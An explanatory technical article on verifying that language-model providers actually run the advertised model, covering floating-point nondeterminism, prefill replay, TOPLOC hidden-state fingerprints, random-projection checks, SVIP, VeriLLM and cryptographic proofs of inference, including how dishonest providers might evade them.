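# Checking that a provider ran the language model it claims when inference is not exactly repeatable

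## Why can an answer not simply be recomputed and compared?

Inference verification means checking that a provider, the company that serves a language model, computed its answers with the model and settings it advertised. A language model is a mathematical function, defined by billions of numbers called weights, that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Inference means running that function on a customer's prompt. The verifier recomputes some of the provider's answers with a reference implementation, which is a set of weights, software and settings that the verifier trusts. Anyone with suitable hardware can be the verifier for a model with public weights, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

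Providers have reasons to run something other than what they sell. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that replaces Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, with the 70-billion version, or reroutes requests to another variant when the advertised one is under heavy load. Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, is less drastic. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit copy. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) adds compression of the KV cache, which holds attention values for earlier tokens so that the model can reuse them during generation. It also mentions changes to the system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the customer's text. Such changes may serve the provider's commercial aims without saving computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also lists skipped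 layers, truncated context, a smaller reasoning budget and cached answers to similar earlier requests.

A provider's mistakes can look like a swapped model from outside. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, publishes a test for the many vendors that host its open model. The test replays a fixed set of prompts against a vendor's service. It records why each response ended and which external tools the model called, then compares these with results from Moonshot's own service (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). Some vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity on these coarse statistics, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), but this does not prove that they swapped the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for the later K2 Thinking to misused decoding settings, though it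 also reports widespread gaps between third-party services and Moonshot's own. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of the popular serving engine vLLM, recommends copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the code that lays out a conversation as input text.

Anthropic had this kind of trouble in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) lists three overlapping bugs from the company's postmortem. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted output from three models on various days between August 25 and September 2. A compiler bug in the step that selects the most likely tokens affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Karvonen and colleagues' summary describes the symptoms as coming from one bug. A provider can therefore want verification for its own quality control, even when no one suspects fraud.

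### How a model produces a token

For each token position, the model passes a vector of typically several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies it by weight matrices and mixes in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, another matrix multiplication converts the hidden state into logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. The software then samples one token. At temperature T, token i with logit ℓᵢ has probability proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/T), often after a filter has removed the unlikely candidates. A sampling seed fixes the random draw. In greedy decoding, or temperature zero, the software instead takes the highest-scoring token without a random draw. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the procedure for the next position.

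In theory, the same weights, prompt and seed always give the same text, so a verifier could regenerate an answer and compare it word for word. In September 2025, Horace He tested this for greedy decoding in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The test ran Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The chance that two such runs match is at most the most common text's share, 7.8%, so a verifier that required an exact match would have rejected an honest provider more than nine times in ten.

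### Where honest noise comes from

The cause is rounding. Floating-point formats store a number as a few significant digits and an exponent. Most models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that stores seven binary digits after an implied leading one, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even whole numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties sends it down to 256. The order of addition now matters:

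- (256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

Real GPUs lose less precision than this because they accumulate matrix products in a 32-bit format and round to bf16 when they store the result (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). The error is smaller, but the result still depends on the order of addition. Even with Python's ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, Horace He got 102 different totals by shuffling eight numbers whose true sum is zero.

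A large model computes sums of thousands of products at every layer, and GPUs split each sum into parts that are computed in parallel. Changing the split changes the last digits of the sum, so two correct runs of the same model can differ numerically.

A server processes requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the result of a computation. Horace He and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) both explain that kernels, the GPU programs for individual operations, divide their sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service, which no single customer controls or sees. The content of their requests does not matter, since Cankaya changed the neighboring requests in a batch and never saw their tokens affect the first request. Another common explanation is a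 race between GPU cores, in which whichever core finishes first adds its part first. Horace He rejects this explanation for ordinary inference because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical bits every time. Cankaya did find races, but only in certain kernels for integer-quantized weights.

Other sources of noise remain even at a fixed batch size. A new version of a software library may select a different kernel. GPU generations differ in how many products their matrix units add at once, which fixes the order of addition in hardware, and in how they approximate functions such as the exponential. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's arithmetic across several GPUs, which then combine their partial sums. Giving each GPU whole layers instead left the result unchanged in Cankaya's tests with one, two and four GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models send each token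 through only a few of their sub-networks, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that capacity limits can make a token's route depend on the other sequences in the batch. A rounding difference can also change a close routing decision, which sends the token through different weights and makes the discrepancy larger than a difference in the last digits.

In most positions none of this changes the token, because the leading candidate is well ahead of the others. The Feynman runs were identical for 102 tokens. At the 103rd, after the words giving his date of birth, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two continuations must have had nearly equal logits, so noise determined which one was chosen. Each new token becomes part of the input to every later step, so once two answers diverge, their later differences can't show whether either machine computed correctly.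 The effect is worst in models that reason at length before answering, where *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces changes in accuracy to small rounding differences in early tokens.

### Replaying the answer instead of regenerating it

A verifier can avoid the divergence through prefill replay, which runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the reference model in a single parallel pass instead of generating a new answer. At position 500, the reference model computes the hidden state and logits from the provider's first 499 tokens, even if it would have generated different ones. A flipped token at position 103 therefore counts as one small disagreement, and the verifier can still compare the positions after it. The verifier can check its results against the provider's tokens or against a fingerprint, which is a short summary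 of hidden states or logits that the provider recorded during generation.

Replay is also faster than generation. To generate each token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, but it does little arithmetic with them. For a model with 8 billion weights in bf16, it reads 16 gigabytes at each step. The next step cannot start until the token is known, so Ong and colleagues describe generation as limited by data movement. In replay, all the tokens are known beforehand, so the GPU can process them in parallel and read the weights once for the whole sequence. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. But the parallel pass uses different matrix shapes, and often different kernels, from step-by-step generation, so replay adds some noise of its own even on the same type of GPU.

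### The check as a hypothesis test

With the text held fixed, the verifier still needs a rule for how much disagreement to accept. Karvonen and colleagues set this up as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis H₀, the provider followed the agreed specification (weights, precision, sampling settings, seed) and every discrepancy is honest noise. Under H₁ the provider departed from it somewhere. Each token t gets a score sₜ that grows with the disagreement. The verifier combines the scores of n tokens, for instance as their mean,

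S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n,

and flags the provider if S exceeds a threshold τ. The number n is the evidence size. Papers often call it the batch size, but it has nothing to do with the serving batch. A single token seldom settles anything, since a quantized model picks the same token as the original most of the time.

The verifier has to set the threshold by measurement. It runs the correct model on trusted machines and records the scores. It may use one setup, or pool scores from several it considers acceptable, with different GPUs or degrees of parallelism, into a single baseline. Pooling makes an honest provider less likely to be wrongly flagged because its hardware differs from the verifier's, but it also widens the range of scores accepted as honest, which makes a small substitution harder to detect.

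Cai and colleagues state the null hypothesis differently for a customer who sees only text. Their hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the provider's distribution over answers equals the advertised model's. This is a weaker requirement than matching a replay with a known seed, which tests the particular answer. The provider may return any answer the advertised model could have drawn, as long as answers occur in the right proportions.

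The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that the check wrongly flags. Raising the threshold τ lowers this rate but lets more cheating through. Researchers compare checks without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, which is the chance that a cheating sample scores as more suspicious than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

A check can have a high AUC and still fail when few false positives are allowed. Suppose a verifier scores 100 honest samples and 100 from a quantized model. Ninety-five honest samples score 1, five from an unusual GPU score 3, and every quantized sample scores 2. The quantized sample has the higher score in 95 × 100 = 9,500 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.95. A threshold of 1.5 catches every quantized sample but also flags 5% of honest ones. To keep false positives to 1%, the verifier must move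 the threshold above 3, where it catches nothing. AUC at 1% FPR reflects this failure because it counts only thresholds with at most 1% false positives. On a scale where guessing is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1, the example scores just under 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues report this stricter measure because false accusations may be costly in deployment.

### Exact repetition and exact proof

Statistical tests would be unnecessary if honest providers' machines produced results that matched to the last bit. Batch-invariant kernels remove one source of mismatch by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 of He's Feynman runs were identical. They also slowed inference. Generating 1,000 short completions from Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 42 seconds instead of 26, though He had not put much effort into optimizing the kernels. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese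 developer, claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels used for its V4 models.

These kernels give identical results only on the same type of GPU with the same software. If a provider uses H200s and its verifier uses A100s, the chips still round differently. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real deployments mix GPU types and custom kernels, and customers may want to compare providers that don't share a stack.

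Cankaya's results qualify this point. With unmodified engines, outputs matched bit for bit when the hardware model, software versions, quantization kernel, degree of tensor parallelism and batch size were all the same, even on different physical cards of the same model. A program running only on CPUs also reproduced the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs. Most of these tests covered single blocks of the small model Qwen3-4B, with one validation of a full pass through its 36 layers. So the verifier doesn't need to own the provider's hardware, but it has to know the provider's configuration in detail, including the number of requests in each batch, and somebody has to model every kernel involved.

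A provider can instead produce a cryptographic proof, a mathematical certificate that a particular computation gave a particular output. Anyone can check the certificate without repeating the computation. There are two accounts of how long zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, takes. Ong and colleagues write that it takes 986 seconds to generate a proof for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and 803 seconds to validate it. Karvonen and colleagues say the 986 seconds went to a cryptographic commitment made before the proof, and the 803 seconds to generating the proof.

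Other measurements suggest that the 803 seconds is proving time, not validation time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds to prove inference for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 2.36 seconds to verify it, so a validation time of 803 seconds for a model twice the size is implausible. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) puts proving for the 13-billion model at roughly 15 minutes, for an input of 2,048 tokens. That input length also undermines the estimate in both *TOPLOC* and *DiFR* of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. The estimate assumes 803 seconds for every token, but a proof that takes that long already covers about 2,000 positions, so a prover could cover a finished answer in one pass, much as replay does.

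By late 2026, proving took far less computation than before, but still much more than inference itself. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Across the sequence lengths tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Sable's own serving engine, and about 90 times as long as in a fast commercial-style engine using 8-bit precision. The proof occupies 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve, applied to the 400-billion-weight Llama 4, needs 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove the single next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify it. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times that of an ordinary pass over the prompt. *Seal, Then Sample*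 (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random selection of a model's pieces. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, Lim and Yong proved five of 163 pieces in 1,259 seconds, so a single falsified piece in the model's interior had a 1.9% chance of being selected.

Besides being slow, these proofs apply to exact integer arithmetic, so each system first replaces the floating-point model with an integer approximation. Sable's version picks the same greedy token as the bf16 original at 86.3% of positions, and Lim and Yong's agrees with its floating-point reference at about 85%. Song points out that a provider that keeps serving the bf16 model will eventually return an honest answer that it cannot validly prove. Song's design, however, accepts native floating-point runs, within a tolerance, and checks only a sample of the work. At its default settings, it would pass a provider that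 skipped just under half of the computation. Proving a response from a model of 0.6 billion weights with this design took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Merbaum and colleagues' method avoids almost all of the computation needed to generate a proof. The server sends the customer the result of every large matrix multiplication, and the customer checks these results with a fast randomized test and does the remaining arithmetic itself. A laptop can check Llama 4 this way at 7 to 15 tokens per second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The integer rounding reduces accuracy only slightly here, but the provider still has to replace its usual serving engine with one that multiplies in modular integer arithmetic.

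## How can a short hash of hidden states survive rounding differences?

After a replay, the verifier has a hidden state for every token position, and the provider computed its own for the same positions while generating the answer. Comparing them directly would require the provider to send a vector for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector holds 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 kilobytes in bf16, while a token is only a few letters long, so the provider needs to send something much shorter.

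Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 turn data of any length into a short string, but they can't match hidden states that differ slightly from rounding. When one input bit changes, a good cryptographic hash changes about half of its output bits, so two states that differ only in the last digit of one number get unrelated hashes, just as states from two different models would. Ong and colleagues raise this problem with VeriSplit, an earlier scheme that hashes activations cryptographically and so can't tolerate small numerical differences between honest runs.

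A locality-sensitive hash gives similar inputs similar hashes, and the difference between two hashes indicates how far apart the inputs were. The verifier can set a limit on that difference. TOPLOC is a locality-sensitive hash for the last hidden state, the one after the final layer.

### What the provider records

For every 32 generated tokens, the provider's server finds the 128 largest values in the last hidden states and records their positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 hidden-state vectors, joined end to end, contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, so each position is a whole number between 0 and 131,071. The server discards the other values.

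TOPLOC stores a polynomial that gives each of the 128 values when evaluated at that value's position, instead of sending the positions and values as two lists. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points with distinct positions, and its 128 coefficients replace both lists.

Ordinary decimal arithmetic would add new rounding errors at this step, so TOPLOC uses whole numbers. It reads the 16 bits of each bf16 value as an integer (5.25 becomes 16,552) and calculates modulo a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after division. This keeps the coefficients small and exact.

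The positions need the same treatment because 131,071 doesn't fit in 16 bits. The server divides each position by a modulus m and keeps the remainder. If two positions left the same remainder, the polynomial would need two values at one point, so the server searches for an m that gives 128 different remainders. It stores m with the coefficients.

A toy case with three values shows the procedure. Suppose the largest values are at positions 5, 12 and 19, and their bits read as 3, 5 and 1. A position modulus of 7 fails, since all three positions leave the remainder 5. A modulus of 5 gives 0, 2 and 4. With the polynomial arithmetic done modulo 7, the server looks for P(x) = a + bx + cx² such that:

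- P(0) = a = 3
- P(2) = 3 + 2b + 4c = 5, which simplifies to b + 2c = 1
- P(4) = 3 + 4b + 16c = 1, which simplifies to 4b + 2c = 5, since 16 leaves the remainder 2 and −2 is equivalent to 5

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives 3b = 4, so b = 6, because 3 × 6 = 18 leaves the remainder 4. Then 2c = 1 − 6 = −5, which is equivalent to 2, so c = 1. The polynomial is P(x) = 3 + 6x + x². As a check, P(2) = 19 leaves the remainder 5 and P(4) = 43 leaves the remainder 1. The fingerprint is the modulus 5 and the coefficients 3, 6 and 1.

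At full size, the paper's appendix describes a search for m that runs from 65,536 down to 32,769. The first candidate worked in about 88% of cases. The sample fingerprints in the library that Ong and colleagues released begin with 65,497 instead. This number is prime, and only a prime modulus guarantees that steps like the one from 3b = 4 to b = 6 have a solution. It is also larger than 65,407, the highest integer for any finite bf16 value. The library therefore probably uses 65,497 both for the polynomial arithmetic and as the first candidate for m. That would avoid a rare clash, since remainders of 3 and 65,500 are different modulo 65,536 but identical modulo 65,497.

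### What the verifier compares

The verifier replays the answer, finds the 128 largest values in its own hidden states, and reduces their positions modulo the stored m. It then evaluates the provider's polynomial at those points. This gives 128 pairs, each with one value from the verifier and one from the provider.

Comparing the coefficients directly would fail for the same reason as comparing cryptographic hashes. If the verifier in the toy case found 2 instead of 1 at position 19, its polynomial would be 3 + 4x + 2x², with two of the three coefficients changed. If the verifier instead evaluates the provider's polynomial at the three points, it gets 3, 5 and 1, which differ from its own values of 3, 5 and 2 only by 1 at position 19.

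The same evaluation also checks the positions. If the verifier's third-largest value were at position 18, the remainder would be 3, and P(3) = 30 leaves a remainder of 2, which is unrelated to the value the provider stored. At full size, an unrelated number would have the right exponent only about once in 256 times.

The exponent and the mantissa are the two parts of a bf16 number that TOPLOC compares. The 8-bit exponent gives the nearest power of two at or below the number's size, and the 7-bit mantissa divides the distance to the next power of two into 128 steps. For example, 5.25 is 40 steps above 4, and 5.3125 is 42 steps above it. Their exponents match and their mantissas differ by 2. For bf16, the verifier rejects a fingerprint if any one of these limits is exceeded:

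| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pairs with different exponents, out of 128 | 38 |
| Mean mantissa difference, where exponents match | 10 steps |
| Median mantissa difference, where exponents match | 8 steps |

An early release of the code from Ong and colleagues expresses the first limit as 90 matching exponents, which is 128 minus 38.

The check has to allow some exponent mismatches in honest runs because neighboring numbers can have different exponents. The bf16 number just below 8 is 7.96875, which has an exponent of 2 and a mantissa of 127. A tiny rounding error can turn it into 8, which has an exponent of 3 and a mantissa of 0. Comparing those mantissas would make the difference look large, so TOPLOC compares mantissas only where the exponents agree. Rounding can also swap the 128th and 129th largest values, which puts one position outside the provider's list.

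The mantissa limits are loose. Ten steps is 4% to 8% of a value, depending on where it lies between two powers of two. In the library's example, the verifier's activations are all 1% larger than the provider's, but the exponents all match and the mean mantissa error is between 1 and 2 steps, so a distortion of this size would pass easily.

### Why the largest values are stable

The rounding error in a long sum depends mainly on the size of the terms. A small result often comes from large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so the error can be a large fraction of the result. The largest values in a hidden state are less affected.

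Ong and colleagues compared the exponents of the top 128 values across 2,000 queries. Of the 256,000 exponents, 254,693 (99.5%) matched exactly. Each set of 128 had an average of 0.65 mismatches, far below the limit of 38.

These numbers also show that rounding the values more coarsely before hashing them would not make a cryptographic hash reliable. Keeping only the exponents is already very coarse rounding. If mismatches were independent, all 128 exponents would agree in just 52% of honest fingerprints, and all 16 fingerprints in a 512-token answer would agree about three times in 100,000. Mismatches may cluster in a few answers, which would make failures less frequent, but many honest providers would still fail a check that demands exact agreement.

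Mantissas vary more than exponents, and Ong and colleagues found that mantissa errors grow slowly as an answer gets longer. This is expected because each new token depends on cached values for all the earlier ones, and those values carry rounding errors. The limits are the same at every position, so an honest provider's safety margin shrinks as the answer goes on. The example command in the early release stops at 512 generated tokens, but reasoning models can write many thousands. A verifier would have to measure how the errors grow in answers that long before relying on the same limits.

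### Size and cost

A fingerprint for 32 tokens has 128 coefficients of two bytes each and a two-byte modulus:

128 × 2 + 2 = 258 bytes.

The sample fingerprints in the library, which keep only four values, fit this formula and take up 4 × 2 + 2 = 10 bytes. A fingerprint that keeps 128 values takes up 128 × 2 + 2 = 258 bytes. The full hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for 32 tokens would take up 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, about 1,016 times as much, which is the thousandfold saving that Ong and colleagues report. Most of the saving comes from discarding all but 128 of the values. The polynomial makes the fingerprint about three times smaller, since 128 values with ordinary four-byte positions would take up 768 bytes.

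The fingerprints take about 8 bytes per token, or about 16 kilobytes for a 2,000-token answer. Their size does not depend on the model's width, so doubling the width of the hidden states would double the compression ratio.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, timed TOPLOC on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 with an A100 GPU. Fingerprinting took the provider 141 milliseconds after a 10.2-second inference, an overhead of 1.4%. Verification took 81 milliseconds, about 125 times faster than the inference. The library's description gives a similar figure, with validation up to 100 times faster than the original inference. Both speedups are far larger than the throughput gain that Karvonen and colleagues report for replay. The figures probably measure different things, because a busy server uses each reading of the weights for many customers, which gives replay less of an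 advantage than it has over generating a single answer alone. The verifier also has to hold the whole model, and it used 71 gigabytes of GPU memory in the *TensorCommitments* test.

### How much does the 100% accuracy claim establish?

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected altered models, prompts and precision with 100% accuracy. They chose the limits of 38, 10 and 8 from error statistics in the same paper, which cover three model families. When a gap separates all the honest runs from all the altered ones, anyone who has seen the data can score 100% by putting a threshold in the gap. The result shows that there was such a gap for these models and alterations. It doesn't provide an error rate for a new model, or for a subtler change whose errors overlap with those of honest runs.

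Even with limits fixed in advance, a finite test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If 2,000 independent honest answers produced no false alarms, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a verifier would flag about 15 of every 10,000 answers from an honest provider. Several fingerprints from one answer add less information than the same number from independent answers, because they share a prompt and a machine.

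Outside tests have found substitutions that the fixed limits miss. Karvonen and colleagues write that a single global threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. Baser and colleagues measured an overall detection rate of 82.59% for TOPLOC, in a test that included alterations designed to escape it. For changes that save the provider money, the rates varied widely:

| Substitution | Detected by TOPLOC |
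|---|---|
| Skipping layers | 97% |
| Replacing layers with low-rank approximations, which need less arithmetic | 73% |
| Serving 4-bit integer weights as 16-bit | 62% |

I would not rely on the exact percentages that Baser and colleagues report. They are promoting a rival scheme, and their comparison lists a detection rate of 0% for the full last-layer activations, even though they describe those activations as a high-accuracy upper bound.

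The test by Karvonen and colleagues is more informative because it separates the effect of the fingerprint from the effect of the limits. They kept TOPLOC's kind of fingerprint but trained a classifier for each model on honest and altered runs. The classifier detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly with relatively few tokens. So the fingerprint contains evidence of the change, but limits wide enough for every model discard much of it.

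But calibration does not remove the noise between honest runs. The hardest case in the test was an 8-bit KV cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with the provider on A100s and the verifier on H200s. Over windows of 32 tokens, the fingerprints needed 7.25 bytes per token (close to TOPLOC's normal 8) to reach an AUC at 1% FPR of 0.95, and 32 bytes per token to reach 0.999.

### Could a cheaper model imitate the last layer?

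TOPLOC checks only the last hidden state. A provider might therefore try to produce nearly the same state for less money by removing some of the middle layers or training a smaller model.

Ong and colleagues reply that such a model would be hard to build. The last hidden state determines the logits, so a model that reproduced it on every prompt would also reproduce the advertised model's answers. It would have the same capability with less computation, which should be very difficult to achieve if the large model is well trained. They concede that the argument is weaker for under-trained models, which don't make full use of their weights. A reduced version of such a model might produce nearly the same final states. The customer would then get answers of about the same quality but pay for computation that never took place.

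The reply also assumes that a cheaper model must imitate the claimed one more closely than the check requires. A cheaper model can pass by matching 90 exponents among the 128 largest values out of 131,072, even if its mantissas are off by several percent on average. It can get the rest of the hidden state wrong, although those values also affect the logits. TOPLOC missed low-rank approximations in about a quarter of Baser and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a different model can be close enough to pass. Tighter limits, calibrated for one model and one set of machines, would make imitation harder.

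A dishonest customer could also exploit the limits. Ong and colleagues warn that someone might search for prompts that make the computation numerically unstable, so that an honest provider fails the check.

A provider can also avoid imitation by writing the answer with a model that is cheaper to run, then running the advertised model once over the finished text to obtain genuine fingerprints. This second step takes only as much compute as a replay. The hidden states are then correct for the text, so TOPLOC cannot detect that another model chose the words. *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), from Prime Intellect, where TOPLOC was developed, acknowledges that the original method covers the computation only up to the last hidden state, and announces a second version that also checks how the provider sampled each token.

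## What other ways are there to compare a model's internal computation?

TOPLOC keeps only the largest numbers in a hidden state. Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, combines all the numbers into a few weighted sums. Other schemes check the computation in pieces, so that no single verifier has to rerun the whole model, or so that a third party can settle a dispute with little computation.

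### Comparing random projections

At each checked token position, the provider has a hidden state a of D numbers, and the verifier's replay gives its own version, â. Both sides generate the same matrix P from a shared seed. P has k rows of D numbers, with k much smaller than D. The rows point in random directions, but each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. The provider sends f = Pa, the verifier computes f̂ = Pâ, and the token's score is the Euclidean distance between them:

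d = ‖f − f̂‖ = √((f₁ − f̂₁)² + … + (fₖ − f̂ₖ)²).

Since the projection is linear, f − f̂ equals P(a − â), so the score depends only on the discrepancy between the two states.

For example, if D = 4, k = 2, and the rows of P are ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1), then the verifier's state (4, 1, −2, 3) has the fingerprint (3, −1).

| Provider | Hidden state | Fingerprint | Distance between fingerprints | Distance between states |
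|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with rounding noise | (4.02, 1, −2, 2.98) | (3, −0.98) | 0.02 | 0.028 |
| Quantized | (4.3, 1.1, −2.1, 3.1) | (3.2, −1) | 0.2 | 0.346 |

A random projection multiplies distances by about √(k/D), here 0.71. Dividing by that factor gives estimates of the original distances, 0.028 and 0.283. The first is exact and the second is somewhat low. The verifier can skip this step because it sets its threshold on the projected distances. A discrepancy of (0.3, 0, −0.3, 0) would give a projected distance of zero, so the verifier would miss it. Every such projection misses some discrepancies, but a discrepancy that doesn't depend on P is unlikely to be one of them.

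The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise. For any n points in D dimensions and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map A into k dimensions such that every pair of points u and v satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Au − Av‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖².

A standard proof shows that k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3) is enough, and that a rescaled random projection has a fair chance of being such a map. This condition does not depend on the original dimension D. For 1,000 points and ε = 0.5, k = 332 is enough.

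Karvonen and colleagues plot results for k = 2, 8 and 32, for which the lemma's guarantee is very weak. The squared distance from one projection has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/k), or 100%, 50% and 25% respectively. Such rough estimates can still work, because the verifier only has to distinguish the noise in an honest provider's results from a larger discrepancy, and it can average over tokens. Averaging helps only if the discrepancies point in different directions at different tokens, because P is the same for every token. The support for using such a small k therefore comes from the measured detection rates.

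### Why matching tokens still carry evidence

Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 95% of tokens often matched the trusted configuration's despite a minor misconfiguration. Suppose the correct model gives the two leading tokens logits of 9.0 and 6.0, and a quantized copy gives them 8.7 and 6.2. Under greedy decoding, both choose the first token, so comparing tokens shows no difference. The logits differ because the hidden states differ, and the projection measures the difference in hidden states. Because every position adds evidence, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. The fingerprints used 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC's for the same detection performance.

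The provider has to modify its serving software to record the fingerprints. To save bandwidth, it can record them for only some tokens, such as every tenth one. It does not have to share its sampling seed.

A cheater can produce valid fingerprints with less computation by using the trick that also defeats TOPLOC, in which a smaller model writes the answer and the advertised model only reads it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating would save neither computation nor memory, because the cheater would need to run the correct model anyway. They are right about memory, but their argument also assumes that no smaller model can predict the k projected numbers. The provider knows P, so it could train a small network to predict them within the tolerance.

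### SVIP trains a network to recognize the model

*SVIP* (2024), an earlier scheme, uses small trained networks for the check, so the customer never runs the language model. Training adjusts these networks so that the advertised model's hidden states lead to the right label. The customer holds a secret string of 48 bits, and a labeling network converts the prompt and the secret into a label of 128 numbers. The provider feeds its hidden states and an encoding of the secret into a four-layer transformer and returns the output. The customer uses another small network to predict the label from this output, and accepts the answer if the distance between the predicted and true labels is within a set tolerance.

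The experiments used real conversations, five advertised models with 13 to 70 billion weights, and six substitutes with at most 7 billion. Such swaps should be much easier to detect than a swap to a quantized copy, whose hidden states stay close to the original's. In their own comparison, Baser and colleagues reported that SVIP had a 67% detection rate and needed 20 kilobytes of data per token. Verification took 5.6 milliseconds, but training the networks took 261 minutes and must be repeated for each new model.

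### VeriLLM divides the replay among verifiers

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for networks of GPUs that belong to strangers. Each group of machines holds one segment of the model's layers. During generation, one machine in each group records the hidden states that leave its segment and publishes a commitment to them, a short value that prevents anyone from changing them unnoticed. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each number and then repeatedly hashing groups of hashes until only the root remains. The machine can later reveal a single number and prove that it belongs to the tree by supplying a few hashes.

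A verifier replays only its own segment, using the recorded states from the previous segment as input. It then compares the numbers in its output with those in the recorded output, allowing differences within a tolerance, so the commitments don't have to match between machines.

Like TOPLOC, VeriLLM compares exponents and mantissas separately, but it does not restrict itself to the largest values. Wang and colleagues published counts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which give these rates for samples of 1,024 values:

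| Statistic | Limit | Honest run, Apple M4 and RTX 5090 | Quantized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values with different exponents | below 5% | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Small mantissa difference, where exponents match | above 80% | 80.8% | 23.5% |
| Large mantissa difference, where exponents differ | above 75% | 76.7% | 58.2% |

The last limit makes sense, though it looks reversed, because exponent mismatches in honest runs usually come from rounding across a power of two, which changes the mantissa sharply. A fourth limit requires the mean difference to be within 0.01 of zero.

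The quantized run clearly fails, but the honest run only just passes. In the honest sample of 64 values, the second and third rates are 79% and 67%, so an honest provider would fail under these limits. The honest sample of 3,584 values, the full width of this model's hidden state, has one exponent mismatch, while the sample of 1,024 has 30, so the two samples cannot come from the same state. Results from one model and one pair of devices are not enough to tell which sample is typical.

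The verifiers may cheat too. Because most answers are honest, a verifier could approve everything without doing any work. VeriLLM makes each verifier commit to its own result for the last token before a random function chooses which values it must reveal. At least a fraction θ of the revealed values must lie within ε of the provider's. If a share α of the verifier's values is wrong, the probability that n sampled values all pass is (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 10%, 70 samples reduce this to below 0.1%. This calculation assumes that a single wrong value fails the verifier, but if θ is 85%, a verifier with 10% wrong values becomes more likely to pass as the sample grows.

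In tests with deliberate attacks, VeriLLM detected more than 99.9% of runs with 8-bit weights and activations. To catch a provider that lets a cheaper model write the text, the verifier of the last segment also checks that the recomputed logits lead to the provider's token. With greedy decoding, this reveals the cheaper model at any checked position where the two models' top tokens differ. With random sampling, the verifier also needs to know the random draws.

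For a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, the verifiers' replay took 33 milliseconds and inference took 1,278.

### TensorCommitments checks random entries

Baser and colleagues' scheme needs no replay. The provider commits to the hidden states after every block of the model by fitting a polynomial through them and publishing a short value derived from it. The verifier chooses entries at random only after this commitment, and the provider then sends those numbers with a proof that they are the committed ones.

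An opened entry can still be wrong, because a cheater can commit to the states of a cheaper model. The verifier therefore also checks the entry's inputs against the commitment, recomputes the entry from those inputs with the public weights, and accepts it if the two values differ by at most ε_tol.

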